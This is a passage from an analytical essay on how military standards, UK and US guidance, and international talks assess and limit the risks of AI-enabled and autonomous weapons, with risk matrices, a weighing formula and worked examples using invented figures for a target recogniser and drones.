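| 4 Negligible | Injury or illness that costs no working day | Minimal | Under $100,000 |

Any one of the three kinds of harm is enough for a Catastrophic rating, so the loss of an empty $12 million drone is rated the same as the death of an ambulance crew. A single death also reaches the highest category, so a mistaken attack on a crowded hospital is rated the same as one on a lone driver.

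The next judgement is how likely the mishap is. An appendix, which is guidance and not a requirement, attaches example numbers to the words.

| Probability | Over the life of one item | Example range |
|---|---|---|
| A Frequent | Likely to occur often | 1 in 10 or more |
| B Probable | Will occur several times | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 |
| C Occasional | Likely to occur sometime | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 |
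| D Remote | Unlikely, but possible | 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000 |
| E Improbable | So unlikely that one can assume it will not happen | Under 1 in a million |
| F Eliminated | Cannot occur | None |

The Department of Defense generally prefers representative frequency data to verbal descriptions of likelihood, but accepts descriptions when there are no such data. Engineers who use numbers must document their definitions. The appendix lets them count mishaps per missile firing, per flight hour or over an item's whole life, and the choice can change the rating. For example, a 1-in-2,000 chance of a mishap per attack is rated Remote, but over 1,000 attacks the chance of at least one mishap is 39%, which is rated Frequent.

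The Remote band is also much wider than Probable and Occasional, spanning a factor of 1,000 while they each span a factor of ten. So a control that cut the chance from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 500,000 would leave the rating unchanged. Engineers may use Eliminated only when the hazard is gone, which training and warnings cannot achieve.

The matrix then gives a risk level for each pairing.

| | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
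|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

A hazard that could kill someone ranks at least Medium unless engineers remove it. But Medium fills eight of the twenty cells and includes both a death with a chance below one in a million and minor injuries that happen all the time. An official who sees only "Medium" does not know which of these to expect. This problem is separate from the mathematical faults of such grids.

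Organisations may adapt the tables with formal approval. AEDC, a US Air Force test centre, rates as Low any risk the standard rates as Medium or Low, and a squadron commander or director can accept it. A hazard with a one-in-two-million chance of killing someone would be Medium under the standard but Low at AEDC.

Engineers reduce risk by working down a list of controls, from most to least effective. The first is a design without the hazard. Next come design changes that make the mishap less likely or less severe, then engineered safety features, then warning devices, and finally signs, procedures, training and protective equipment. For Catastrophic and Critical hazards, engineers should avoid relying only on the last group, which includes procedures such as an order telling drone crews to look twice for ambulances.

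The risk level does not determine which controls to use. LaRue and Ruiz (2025), in *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance*, find little in MIL-STD-882E about specific mitigation strategies for each level. They suggest borrowing safety measures from ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for electrical and electronic systems. Panwar's hierarchy has a similar gap.

### Authority in place of failure probability

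Using the matrix requires a probability, but past failures are a poor basis for estimating one, even for software that does not learn. Most military software serves a single application, so there are few similar programs to compare it with. The Department of Defense therefore considers the failure probability of a single software function "difficult at best" to determine, and rules out basing it on historical data.

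One cautious answer is to assume that the software always fails. Engineers often use a fault tree, a diagram that combines the failure probabilities of a system's parts into a probability for the whole. Smith quotes a joint-service handbook that requires engineers to set the probability of software errors to 1 unless some analysis supports a lower figure. The other parts of the system must then provide all the safety. But an untested recogniser and one with a thousand hours of unanalysed testing would both get a 1, so the figure does not help a manager decide which software needs more work.

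MIL-STD-882E instead classifies software by how much authority it has. If software can act alone, every serious fault can do harm, whereas independent safeguards may catch some faults in software that only advises. Engineers can usually judge the software's authority from the design before testing starts. Authority and severity together give a "software criticality index", which sets the minimum amount of analysis and testing. Unlike autonomy in Panwar's model, authority does not set the risk level.

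The last four columns of this table give the index for each severity category.

| Control category | What the software does | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Autonomous | Controls hazardous hardware, and nothing can detect a fault and safely intervene | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 Semi-autonomous | Controls hazardous hardware but leaves time for independent safeguards, or displays information on which an operator must act immediately | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
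| 3 Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that someone or something else must complete, or informs critical decisions, with redundant safeguards for each hazard | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 Influential | Gives an operator safety-related information, but no action is needed to avoid a mishap | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 No safety impact | Neither controls hazardous hardware nor supplies safety information | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

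Index 5 requires no safety work, and index 4 requires safety-specific testing. Index 3 requires in-depth safety-specific testing, plus analysis of the software's requirements and architecture. Index 2 adds analysis of the design, and index 1 adds analysis of the code. The services' joint software safety authorities (JS-SSA) published a guide to these tasks, *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (2018).

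The index becomes a risk level only if the team does not finish the required work, and an index of 1 does not make a design unacceptable. Incomplete work counts as a High contribution to the system's risk at index 1, Serious at index 2, Medium at index 3 and Low at index 4. The programme manager must then either pay for the missing work or prepare a formal risk assessment for someone to accept.

If the team does the work and finds a defect, the second appendix gives example criteria for rating it by how many safeguards remain. A defect is High if it can lead directly to a Catastrophic or Critical mishap, or if no independent interlock could stop one. It is Serious if one interlock or human action remains, Medium if two remain, and Low if three remain.

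Engineers can use this approach when they have no failure rate, and it puts most of their effort where a fault could do the most harm. It does not measure how reliable the software is, so a team could complete every task for index 1 and still not know how often its recogniser mislabels ambulances in dust.

### A recogniser that advises, then fires

Suppose an army fits the recogniser to the gun of an armoured vehicle. The recogniser marks vehicles as military trucks, and a gunner checks each one through a separate optical sight before firing. An independent circuit also blocks the gun if the target has a working ambulance transponder. Later, the army lets the recogniser fire the gun by itself. The figures below are invented.

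The severity is Catastrophic in both cases, because the ambulance crew could die. Suppose that 1 in 200 of the targets the recogniser proposes is an ambulance without a working transponder, and that the gunner rejects nine out of ten of these. The chance of a wrongful attack is then 1 in 2,000 per proposed target, which is Remote, so the matrix gives Serious. Without the gunner the chance is 1 in 200, which is Occasional, and the risk becomes High. The Serious rating depends heavily on the gunner's vigilance. If the gunner rejected only half of the ambulances, the chance would be 1 in 400, which is also Occasional, and the risk would be High even with the gunner.

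A real team would probably lack these numbers and rely more on the control categories. While the recogniser only informs a critical decision, it belongs in category 3 if the gunner and the circuit count as enough independent protection. Once it can fire, it moves to category 2 because the circuit can still stop it. If the army also removed the circuit, the recogniser would be in category 1.

| | Advises the gunner | Fires by itself, circuit kept | Fires by itself, no circuit |
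|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | Remote | Occasional | At least Occasional |
| Level in the risk matrix | Serious | High | High |
| Control category | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Criticality index | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Required analysis | Requirements, architecture, design | The same, plus code | The same, plus code |
| Level of a known mislabelling defect, by counting safeguards | Medium | Serious | High |

The two risk levels in the first column differ because the appendix counts safeguards regardless of how often they work. The gunner counts as one safeguard whether they recognize nine out of ten ambulances or none.

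The army needs a new acceptance decision for the High risk, but the only extra technical work is to analyse the code. Analysing the code may reveal little about a neural network, because the code mostly multiplies numbers and the mislabelling comes from weights the network learned from its training images. The Department of Defense includes data in its definition of software, but the required tasks do not mention training data.

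Two engineers could also disagree about the adviser's category. If the gunner has only a second to react and must trust the label, category 2 may fit better, which gives an index of 1 even though the recogniser has no authority to fire. An engineer who thinks the recogniser merely influences the gunner might choose category 4, which gives an index of 3. The definitions make category 4 harder to justify because they reserve its term "safety-related" for Marginal and Negligible harm, though the table has an entry for category 4 and Catastrophic harm.

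### Revising the standard for AI

The Pentagon last changed the standard on 27 September 2023, to add civilian harm. The new definition covers civilian casualties and damage to civilian objects from military operations during hostilities and, "to the extent practicable", wider effects on civilian life such as the loss of essential services. Programmes must now identify any civilian-harm requirements that apply to their system and write them into its specifications. Hales traces the change to a 2022 action plan that called for safety reviews of future weapons to consider features such as the ability to abort an attack after launch or adjust the size of an explosion. None of the amendments that Hales lists changes the severity categories or the matrix, so a civilian's death is still rated the same as a soldier's.

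In *Determining Safety Risks for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Systems*, Green (2023) noted that MIL-STD-882E had no guidance on AI or machine learning. The US Air Force had drafted a successor, MIL-STD-882F, in January 2021. The draft's cover letter called the existing guidance on these subjects "woefully lacking" and pointed out that software hazard analysis had long assumed deterministic software, which always responds to the same input in the same way. The draft was to include a criticality matrix and index for AI, but both were unfinished.

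Green also described possible additions, including a set of guidelines by the US Navy engineer Bruce Nagy with fourteen tasks that cover an AI function from its requirements to its testing. Under other proposals, safety engineers would look for hazards in the data sets. For the gun, they could check whether the training images contain any dusty ambulances, which an analysis of the code would not reveal.

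*MIL-STD-882E* (DeLuca and Vega, 2024) reports that a technical group under the joint working group had found 62 gaps in the standard by October 2024. The technical group gave each gap a priority and proposed a general correction. The working group scheduled six meetings to review the list and prepared to ask standards bodies whether they could supply an alternative. If the working group recommended a revision and the Defense Standardization Council agreed, the Air Force would prepare MIL-STD-882F in increments and then plan a further version, 882G. The Pentagon's AI office, which also belongs to the working group, became the Super Intelligence Office in November 2026, according to Soldier Systems' *Department of War Redesignates CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026).

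The safety office of the US Army's Aviation and Missile Command has started updating its software safety regulation, 385-17, for AI. The revision covers the criteria for severity and for the software's control authority, how rigorous the work must be, and the assessment of defects and remaining risk. Mutuel argues in *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications* that local initiatives are needed because technology is moving too fast for the deliberate revision of regulations.

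Mutuel expects to be asked to release systems that range from simple assistance to AI decisions that a person can override, but not systems whose decisions nobody can override. The office's concerns include whether training covers the cases that matter for safety, and whether the models used for testing are independent of those used for training. The office has begun to supplement its hazard analyses with STPA.

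MIL-STD-882F does not appear to have been published as of late 2026. GlobalSpec's catalogue entry, *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023), lists the 2023 version as active and the most current, and the Pentagon's research and engineering office, USD(R&E), says the working group is updating it. For now, a programme that wants AI-specific criteria has to find them outside the standard or get approval for its own.

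### The UK's approval ratings

Under the UK MOD directive JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), each use of AI gets an overall ethical risk rating that determines who must approve it. Assessors consider impact and likelihood together and choose from five ratings: Minor, Moderate, Major, Severe and Critical. The directive gives no numerical values for these ratings and leaves the detailed framework to separate guidance.

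The five ratings correspond to three levels of approval. The part of the ministry that runs the project, such as one of the armed services, approves Minor and Moderate cases. Major cases go to a defence-wide committee. Cases at the top of the scale go to the Second Permanent Under-Secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants, or exceptionally to ministers. Even a cheap project can therefore go to a minister if its ethical risk is high enough. If severe harm is already occurring or a catastrophic risk is present, the ministry must safely halt development or use until it can manage the risk.

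Panwar would find the directive's treatment of system types too permissive. The MOD refuses to list acceptable and unacceptable systems because it holds that compliance depends on how a system does something, not on what it does. It accepts that some concepts might be impossible to deliver ethically, but thinks it much more likely that developers can make a concept acceptable by following the directive. The MOD gives special attention to weapons and to novel and contentious uses, but it doesn't rule out any class of weapon in advance.

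### Adding up scores in the DAGR guide

The Pentagon's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence (RAI) Defense AI Guide on Risk (DAGR)* is a voluntary guide meant to prompt discussion, and the answers to its questions are not go/no-go criteria. Assessors sort risks into six kinds: social, technological, operational, political, economic and sustainability. They decide for themselves what counts as a minor, modest, major or extreme consequence, then choose one of four probability bands: very unlikely (up to about 20%), unlikely (21–50%), likely (51–80%) or very likely (above 80%).

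A matrix assigns a score to each pairing of severity and likelihood. In the guide's worked example, a likely risk with an extreme consequence scores 12, and a control that makes it very unlikely reduces the score to 4. Assessors then add the scores within each kind of risk, so three technological risks that score 1, 3 and 3 total 7. These totals have the weakness of all sums of ranks. They also depend on how finely an assessor divides the risks, since splitting one risk into two can raise the total.

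The guide also tries to account for AI systems that depend on each other. If a recogniser has a social total of 7 and assessors judge that it influences a targeting tool with a strength of 30%, they add 2.1 to the tool's own social total. They can also add a share of the tool's total to the recogniser's, using a different percentage. The calculation is simple, but its accuracy depends on the assessors' guess at each percentage.

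The probability bands are too wide for most weapon hazards. In the invented figures for the gun, it attacks an ambulance in 1 of 2,000 proposed attacks with the gunner and 1 of 200 without. Both probabilities fall in the "very unlikely" band per attack, so with an extreme consequence both versions score 4. One example set of thresholds from the DoD requires every risk to score below 6 and each kind of risk to total less than 30. Both versions of the gun would meet the first threshold. The example also requires zero risk of harm to people, which no working gun could meet, so an army would have to set other thresholds for weapons.

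### What counts as harm, and whether the controls work

The three schemes count different things as harm. MIL-STD-882E covers unintended death, injury, illness, environmental damage and loss of property or money. Killing an enemy soldier as planned is not a mishap. Neither is firing a shell that misses an enemy truck, unless it hits something else. The UK directive covers physical and psychological harm and discrimination. Assessors must consider everyone affected, including the targets of military action, and should look at effects on matters such as political freedom, cultural heritage and access to food. The MOD distinguishes these harms from a weapon's intended effects, but still expects the benefits of using AI to outweigh its wider negative effects. DAGR also includes harm to the organisation, such as failed operations, bad publicity or lost funding, so missing the truck would count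 as harm.

The same software can therefore get very different ratings. A recruiting tool that unfairly rejects women would probably be rated as having no safety impact under MIL-STD-882E, yet it could need senior approval in the UK. A "Moderate" rating in one scheme is not equivalent to a "Medium" rating in another, even when the assessors agree on the facts.

The UK rating also depends on the assumption that the controls work, because the MOD bases the level of approval on residual risk. If assessors assume that the gunner will catch most ambulances, they may rate the gun Moderate and keep the decision within the army. The defence-wide committee, which might have asked whether gunners really check, would then never see the case. The MOD requires leaders to keep adequate evidence for their risk decisions, but the assumption has already affected who examines that evidence.

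MIL-STD-882E offers more protection here, because engineers must verify that each control works, and the log keeps the initial rating beside the later ones. In DAGR's example, assessors lower the score as soon as they choose a control. Even with verification, an army can show on a test range that rested gunners reject nine in ten ambulances as targets and still know little about what tired gunners will do under fire.

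## Setting limits on tolerable risk, and the case for prohibition instead

Under MIL-STD-882E and the UK directive, the size of a risk mostly determines who may accept it. Blanchard and colleagues also want the international community to agree on how much risk is too much. Their framework could lead to a complete ban, conditions on use or a voluntary code of conduct, depending on the weapon and its setting. Advocates of prohibition think states should ban some weapons without first weighing their risks in this way.

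### Four determinants from climate research

Blanchard and colleagues adapted their framework from the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate science. In their view, the risks of climate change and autonomous weapons both depend on many interacting factors and on local context, and both need a joint international response. A storm does more harm in a crowded town without a sea wall than on an empty coast, and the harm from a drone's mistake likewise depends on who is nearby and how well they can protect themselves.

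The framework divides risk into four determinants, each with its own "drivers", or contributing factors.

| Determinant | Meaning | Some of the drivers | Example for the drone in the dry region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A possible source of harm | Autonomy, learning in the field, payload, range | The recogniser mislabels dusty vehicles, and the drone carries a cluster munition |
| Exposure | The people and things within reach of the hazard | Civilians, troops, bridges, groundwater | Ambulances share the road with army trucks |
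| Vulnerability | Whatever makes them easier to harm | Lack of information, poor training, inability to leave | The ambulance crew does not know about the drone and has no other road |
| Response | Measures that reduce the risk | Remote deactivation, time limits, audits, liability rules | A software boundary keeps the drone away from the hospital |

Exposure includes values as well as people and objects. A weapon that cannot reliably tell soldiers from civilians endangers the legal principle of distinction, which requires armies to attack only soldiers.

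Panwar's parameters leave out harms that depend on how vulnerable people are. For example, people who depend on medical devices may suffer more from damage to the power supply. A drone could cause harm without malfunctioning. Blanchard and colleagues also cite research on remote warfare in places such as Afghanistan and Pakistan, where some children stopped going to school because of the drones overhead and women under constant stress had more miscarriages.

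Risk drivers aggregate when each adds to the risk independently, as a large warhead and a crowded road do. They compound when they act together. For instance, an operator far from a drone may know less about the scene and also have less time to intervene. They cascade when one sets off another, as when a single malfunction leads to a series of unintended attacks.

Some risks come from outside the weapon. Political pressure may push an army to field it before it has been tested in the conditions it is likely to face, and armies on a joint mission may follow different rules. Regulation also brings risks, since a strict rule could keep out a weapon that would protect civilians better than the one already in use.

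All four determinants influence severity, while likelihood depends mainly on the hazard and the response. But the framework has no rule for converting drivers into ranks, so two assessors could agree on every driver and still choose different ranks.

### The risk grid and its correction for weak knowledge

The next step is a risk matrix with five severity levels and five likelihood bands. Blanchard and colleagues adapted it from an earlier matrix and present it as a starting point. The likelihood scale here runs from 0 (impossible) to 1 (certain), as defined in the text of their paper, although the column heading there gives likelihood as a percentage.

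| Severity | 0–0.2 | 0.2–0.4 | 0.4–0.6 | 0.6–0.8 | 0.8–1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major | Low | High | High | Extreme | Extreme |
| Serious | Negligible | High | High | Extreme | Extreme |
| Moderate | Negligible | Low | High | High | High |
| Light | Negligible | Negligible | Low | High | High |
| Minimal | Negligible | Negligible | Negligible | Negligible | Negligible |

Minimal harm is rated Negligible even when it is certain, and only Major or Serious harm can be rated Extreme. The first column, which covers likelihoods up to a fifth, matters most for weapons, because few armies would field one that went badly wrong more often than that. A weapon that struck an ambulance in one out of six attacks would be rated only Low risk, even if the harm were rated Major.

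The grid also does not specify whether to assess a single attack or a weapon's whole use, and the result depends on that choice, as it does under MIL-STD-882E. If the harm is Major, the same drone could be rated Low for a single attack and High for its whole use.

Blanchard and colleagues acknowledge criticism of risk matrices and mention refinements such as continuous scales with uncertainty bands. They worry more about subjective judgement. If regulators rate similar weapons differently, developers will not know what they must do and may stop taking the ratings seriously.

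They propose adjusting the likelihood for the strength of the evidence, which assessors grade as strong, medium or weak. Suppose assessors put the chance of mistaken targeting in the lowest band on weak evidence, and the chance of an adversary fooling the software in the second band on strong evidence. After the adjustment, the two risks could count as equal. If the harm is Major, the adjustment would raise the risk of mistaken targeting from Low to High.

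For the drone, this is a clear improvement on a bare rating. An army that has tested the recogniser only over farmland could not call the risk in the dry region Low merely because nothing has gone wrong yet, and would have to fly tests there first. The correction is milder than the American practice of setting the probability of unanalysed software errors to 1. But there is no fixed rule for how far weak or medium evidence should move a rating, and grading the evidence is also a matter of judgement.

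### Weighing a principle against a military interest

States cannot decide from a risk level alone whether to tolerate a weapon, so Blanchard and colleagues add the community's risk appetite, which they would infer by weighing the principles at stake against the interest in using the weapon. Their principles come from international humanitarian law and from just war theory, the philosophical tradition on when and how it is right to fight. They would then place each weapon, in a particular configuration and context, in one of three groups: broadly acceptable, acceptable under conditions, or unacceptable. British safety regulators use a similar scheme for hazardous industries.

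For the weighing they propose the Weight Formula of Robert Alexy, a legal philosopher who developed it to describe how principles compete:

$$W_{x,y} = \frac{I_x \cdot W_x}{C_y \cdot W_y}$$

Here *x* is the endangered principle and *y* the competing interest. *I* is how seriously the weapon interferes with the principle, and *C* is how important satisfying the interest is in this situation. The two *W* terms on the right are the abstract weights the community gives to the principle and the interest. A result above 1 favours protecting the principle, so tolerance for the weapon is low, while a result below 1 favours the interest.

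This example uses invented numbers, with low, moderate and high counting as 1, 2 and 4. An army wants to use the drone to protect its troops from artillery. The community gives distinction a high abstract weight (4) and the security interest a moderate one (2). The drone's interference with distinction is moderate (2), and the need for the drone is also moderate (2). The formula gives (2 × 4) / (2 × 2) = 2, which counts against using the drone. If the army confines the drone to a road that ambulances seldom use, the interference falls to low (1) and the result is 1, a tie.

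The result depends on the numbers assigned to the ranks, as it does whenever ranks are multiplied. Scoring "high" as 5 instead of 4 gives 1.25, so distinction prevails, while scoring it as 3 gives 0.75, so the army may fly.

Blanchard and colleagues decline to assign any numbers because states have no established regulatory framework for autonomous weapons and no consensus on their risk levels, and because critics could dismiss any figures as arbitrary. They also note that when principles are hard to compare, it is often impossible to infer abstract weights for them, so the concrete circumstances count for more. Without numbers, the formula is mainly a list of things to discuss.

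Even if states agree on numbers, a legal difficulty remains. Alexy treats principles as goals to achieve as far as circumstances allow, so a strong enough interest can outweigh them in a particular case. Some rules of war cannot be outweighed. For example, the GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025 forbids making civilians the object of an attack, with no exception for pressing military need. The formula is therefore better suited to risks of accidental harm than to such rules.

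### The case for prohibition

The International Committee of the Red Cross wants states to prohibit two kinds of autonomous weapon. One is unpredictable weapons, which it recommended ruling out in 2021, notably because of their indiscriminate effects (quoted in Blanchard and colleagues). It defined these as weapons whose effects users cannot "sufficiently" understand, predict and explain. The reasoning is that commanders must judge whether an attack is lawful before launching it, and they cannot do that without knowing what the weapon will hit.

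The other ban would cover weapons that target people directly. In a joint appeal in August 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and the committee's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, warned that the world was close to crossing a moral red line by letting machines select human targets, according to Digi.no's *FN og Røde Kors advarer mot «drapsroboter»*. They object to a machine choosing a person as a target, so their objection would apply even to a weapon that never made a mistake.

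The ICRC would restrict the remaining autonomous weapons to targets that are "military objectives by nature", such as tanks. They could not be used against a house that became a target only because soldiers occupied it. Under these proposals, an autonomous drone that attacks army trucks could be legal, but only if its users could predict well enough what it would do in dust. An autonomous sentry that shoots at people would be illegal however well it performed.

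The committee does not ask for a similar ban on decision-support software. In its observations on Holland Michel's *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a report it commissioned, it notes that machine-learning tools also fail unpredictably, but it asks only for caution and measures such as letting users check an output against another source and giving them time to think. The difference follows from its view that humans must make the legal decisions about an attack. Software can inform such a decision, but someone who relies on a single output to judge whether a target is lawful has probably not met the duty to consider all available information.

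Reports from Ukraine make the issue less hypothetical. The Asser Institute's *AI Is killing autonomously* (2026) describes a swarm of ten autonomous drones that killed at least two combatants near Bakhmut about two years earlier, probably the first such deaths. A Ukrainian drone maker said that AI identified the targets and that "everything will be dead" in the selected area. However, Digi.no reported in August 2026 that no weapon had yet been confirmed to select and attack people without human involvement.

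If the drone maker's description is right, the attack was in one sense highly predictable, because the users expected everyone in the area to die. A ban on targeting people would cover such a swarm, but a ban on unpredictable weapons might not.

Another argument against risk rating concerns consent. A test pilot can accept a risk for the sake of the army's aims, but the ambulance crew does not share those aims, gains nothing if the drone works, and has no say in the threshold. By this argument, whoever sets a tolerance level for the drone is permitting danger to people who have not consented to it, and a better rating would not change that.

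The argument alone would rule out too much, because it applies equally to artillery. The law of war already permits some incidental harm to civilians who never agreed to it, if the harm is not excessive compared with the expected military advantage. A ban can also shift risk onto people without their consent. Russia said at the UN meeting in September 2026 that autonomous weapons have large advantages for complying with humanitarian law, according to a transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. If that is true of some weapon, banning it would lead to more civilian deaths.

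The consent argument gives the people at risk a strong claim to a say in setting the threshold. Blanchard and colleagues accept something close to this. They list civilians and humanitarian organisations among the relevant stakeholders, and want a legitimate forum with many kinds of participants to set the limits.

### Where to draw the line, and who may draw it

Blanchard and colleagues object that a ban on unpredictable weapons is hard to apply because predictability is a matter of degree. Simple mechanical systems that hardly adapt are at one end, and systems that no army would want to deploy are at the other. Real autonomous weapons lie in between, so the word "sufficiently" in the committee's proposal needs a threshold, and finding one requires some form of assessment. Blanchard and colleagues add that predictability should not be the only criterion, because a component may behave very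 unpredictably but have so little effect that using it is acceptable.

States can ban unpredictable weapons even though predictability is a matter of degree, just as they set speed limits. To enforce the ban, they first need a way to measure or judge predictability. The objection largely does not apply to a ban on human targets, because whether a weapon targets people does not depend on a probability. But some cases are hard to classify under that ban, such as whether a drone that attacks a crewed truck is targeting the truck or the crew.

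Panwar proposes three bans, on autonomous nuclear weapons, weapons that keep learning in the field and weapons that target people. These bans also depend more on the kind of weapon than on matters of degree, so the objection he records, that every weapon is somewhat unpredictable, has limited force against the ban on learning weapons. An inspector with access to the software could find out whether it keeps learning without measuring how predictable the weapon is, though the ban would also cover weapons whose learning changes very little.

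The other two counter-arguments he records are harder to settle. One is that autonomous nuclear weapons have deterrent value. The Weight Formula would count that value as a competing interest, whereas a ban would give it no weight. The other is that armies already design weapons to kill people. The joint appeal implies that the wrong is in letting a machine choose whom to kill, but this will not convince people who judge weapons only by how many they kill.

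Any threshold also needs a community entitled to set it. Blanchard and colleagues look to the international community, but admit that a global community is harder to define than a domestic one. They also leave cultural and political differences out of their analysis, to be settled case by case. Those differences could determine where the threshold is set, because a country under invasion may tolerate more risk than one at peace.

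Advocates of a ban face much the same difficulty, because a treaty binds only the states that join it, and those states can leave. ThePrint mentioned European states withdrawing from the treaty banning landmines because of threats from Russia. However, a ban requires fewer decisions, since states would have to agree once that machines may not target people, instead of agreeing on a tolerance level for each weapon and setting.

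### The UN talks in late 2026

The closest thing to such a community is the 128 states that belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Their expert group met for 30 days over three years and adopted a report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The report contains elements of a possible instrument but does not specify whether the instrument should be binding.

The report also changes the description of a lethal autonomous weapon. Aurel Sari's *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) explains that it now covers weapons and technological components "operating together" that can select and attack a target without an operator's intervention, in a way that results in loss of life. According to a UN transcript, the group's chair said that what matters is a system's capability, not its intended purpose. The US directive, by contrast, exempts some weapons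 because of what their designers and users intend.

Sari thinks the new wording may cover more than states intended. Earlier drafts required the components to be functionally integrated, which would have excluded a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery. In a network of sensors and software, the components that "operate together" may change from one attack to the next. States might then have to legally review equipment that is not a weapon.

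The GGE on LAWS combined prohibition with risk reduction in its December 2025 draft. It prohibited the use of autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, cause unnecessary suffering or otherwise cannot comply with humanitarian law. It also prohibited their use where their effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires in the circumstances. To reduce risk, it recommended limits on targets, area, duration and number of attacks, as well as realistic simulations and measures against biased data. The adopted report changed some of the wording, but the chair's September summary, as recorded in the United Nations transcript, still includes both prohibitions and risk reduction.

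The draft gives neither camp what it most wanted. It has no risk scale or tolerance level, so each state would judge for itself whether it can anticipate a weapon's effects well enough. It also does not ban autonomous weapons that target people, although the ICRC was still asking for such a ban in August. Its prohibitions mostly apply existing law to a new kind of weapon.

Negotiators weakened some elements in the final week. Under the December draft, states were to refrain from making, acquiring or transferring autonomous weapons that they could not use lawfully. In September the chair deleted a paragraph that, according to Austria, dealt with manufacturing and other issues. According to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he explained that some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" might dilute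 existing duties. He also changed a requirement about understanding so that states would have to ensure only that understanding is possible, because actual understanding is difficult to ensure.

At a consultation covered in Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, some participants complained that the text no longer included previously agreed language on predictability, traceability and reliability, and one delegation wanted to prohibit unpredictable systems.

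States also disagreed about what the report was for. Automated Decision Research, in *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), counted more than 70 states that saw the elements as a basis for negotiations. Human Rights Watch, in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), agreed that the elements were sufficient for that purpose, although it thought the report understated the group's progress. According to the United Nations, Turkey told the group that the text created no new obligations and should not become the basis for a binding instrument.

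The decision fell to the convention's review conference in November. By its midpoint, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for it, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law was adequate. Because the convention works by consensus, their opposition was enough to block a treaty mandate.

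Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes the last night from a treaty supporter's viewpoint. At around 2:00, the text included a proposal to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By 3:30, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

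The expert group will work on the instrument in 2027 and 2028 and then recommend either a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. JURIST reported that the conference's Swiss president called this a significant step forward, while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. The new mandate does not commit states to bans or to a shared method of rating risk, and any one state can still block a protocol after the group finishes its work.

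## Estimating risk with numbers

Blanchard and colleagues left numbers out of their Weight Formula, partly because critics could dismiss any figures as arbitrary. Engineers in aerospace and nuclear power have long put probabilities on accidents, including some that have never happened. An army could do the same for a weapon by multiplying the failure rates of its parts, counting failures in tests, or asking experts for estimates.

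### Why assessors want numbers

People can check a numerical estimate against what happens. If an assessor writes that a drone will attack the wrong vehicle in 1 of 100 missions, and it does so in 9 of the first 100, the estimate was almost certainly too low. An assessor who wrote only "occasional" could claim afterward that the word meant about 9 in 100.

Probabilities, unlike ranks, also combine by known rules, and a minister can weigh them against benefits. Suppose an autonomous munition would kill 4 civilians per 1,000 strikes and the artillery it replaces kills 10. If assessors rate both "medium", the minister cannot see the difference.

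Murray, Quarks and colleagues say in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) that specific figures let experts find exactly where they disagree. Two engineers who both say "high" may have very different dangers in mind.

Another reason to use numbers is that British safety practice expects developers to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable". To judge whether another safeguard is worth its cost, a developer needs some idea of how much risk it removes. Ashmore (2014), writing from the UK's defence laboratory, argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that numbers help to show that a system meets this test. He thinks reliability can be measured for some software but that measuring it is impractical for the rest, so standards are unlikely to require it. A developer who only follows a standard may therefore miss chances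 to reduce risk.

The usual objection to numerical risk estimates is false precision. A figure such as 0.4 wrongful attacks per 100 flights looks measured even if somebody guessed it, and people tend to repeat the figure without its uncertainty interval.

### Multiplying failure rates

Probabilistic risk assessment breaks an accident into steps, estimates a probability for each, and combines them. An event tree starts with an event and follows what could happen next, while a fault tree works back from a failure to its causes. According to *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025), the approach gained prominence during the Apollo space programme and then spread to nuclear power, where engineers use it to estimate the chance that a sequence of events will damage a reactor core.

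This example uses invented figures for a loitering munition that circles over an area, finds a military truck and dives into it. An operator watches and can call off the dive over a radio link.

| Step | Probability, given the steps above |
|---|---|
| An ambulance enters the search area during the mission | 0.05 |
| The recogniser labels it a military truck | 0.02 |
| Nobody stops the dive | 0.28 |
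| The munition hits | 0.9 |

The third figure comes from a small fault tree. Nobody stops the dive if the enemy jams the link (0.2) or the operator reacts too late (0.1). If these failures are independent, the chance of at least one of them is

$$P(A \text{ or } B) = P(A) + P(B) - P(A)P(B) = 0.2 + 0.1 - 0.02 = 0.28$$

The chance that a mission ends in a hit on an ambulance is then 0.05 × 0.02 × 0.28 × 0.9 = 0.00025, or about 1 in 4,000. Over 1,000 missions, the chance of at least one such hit is 22%.

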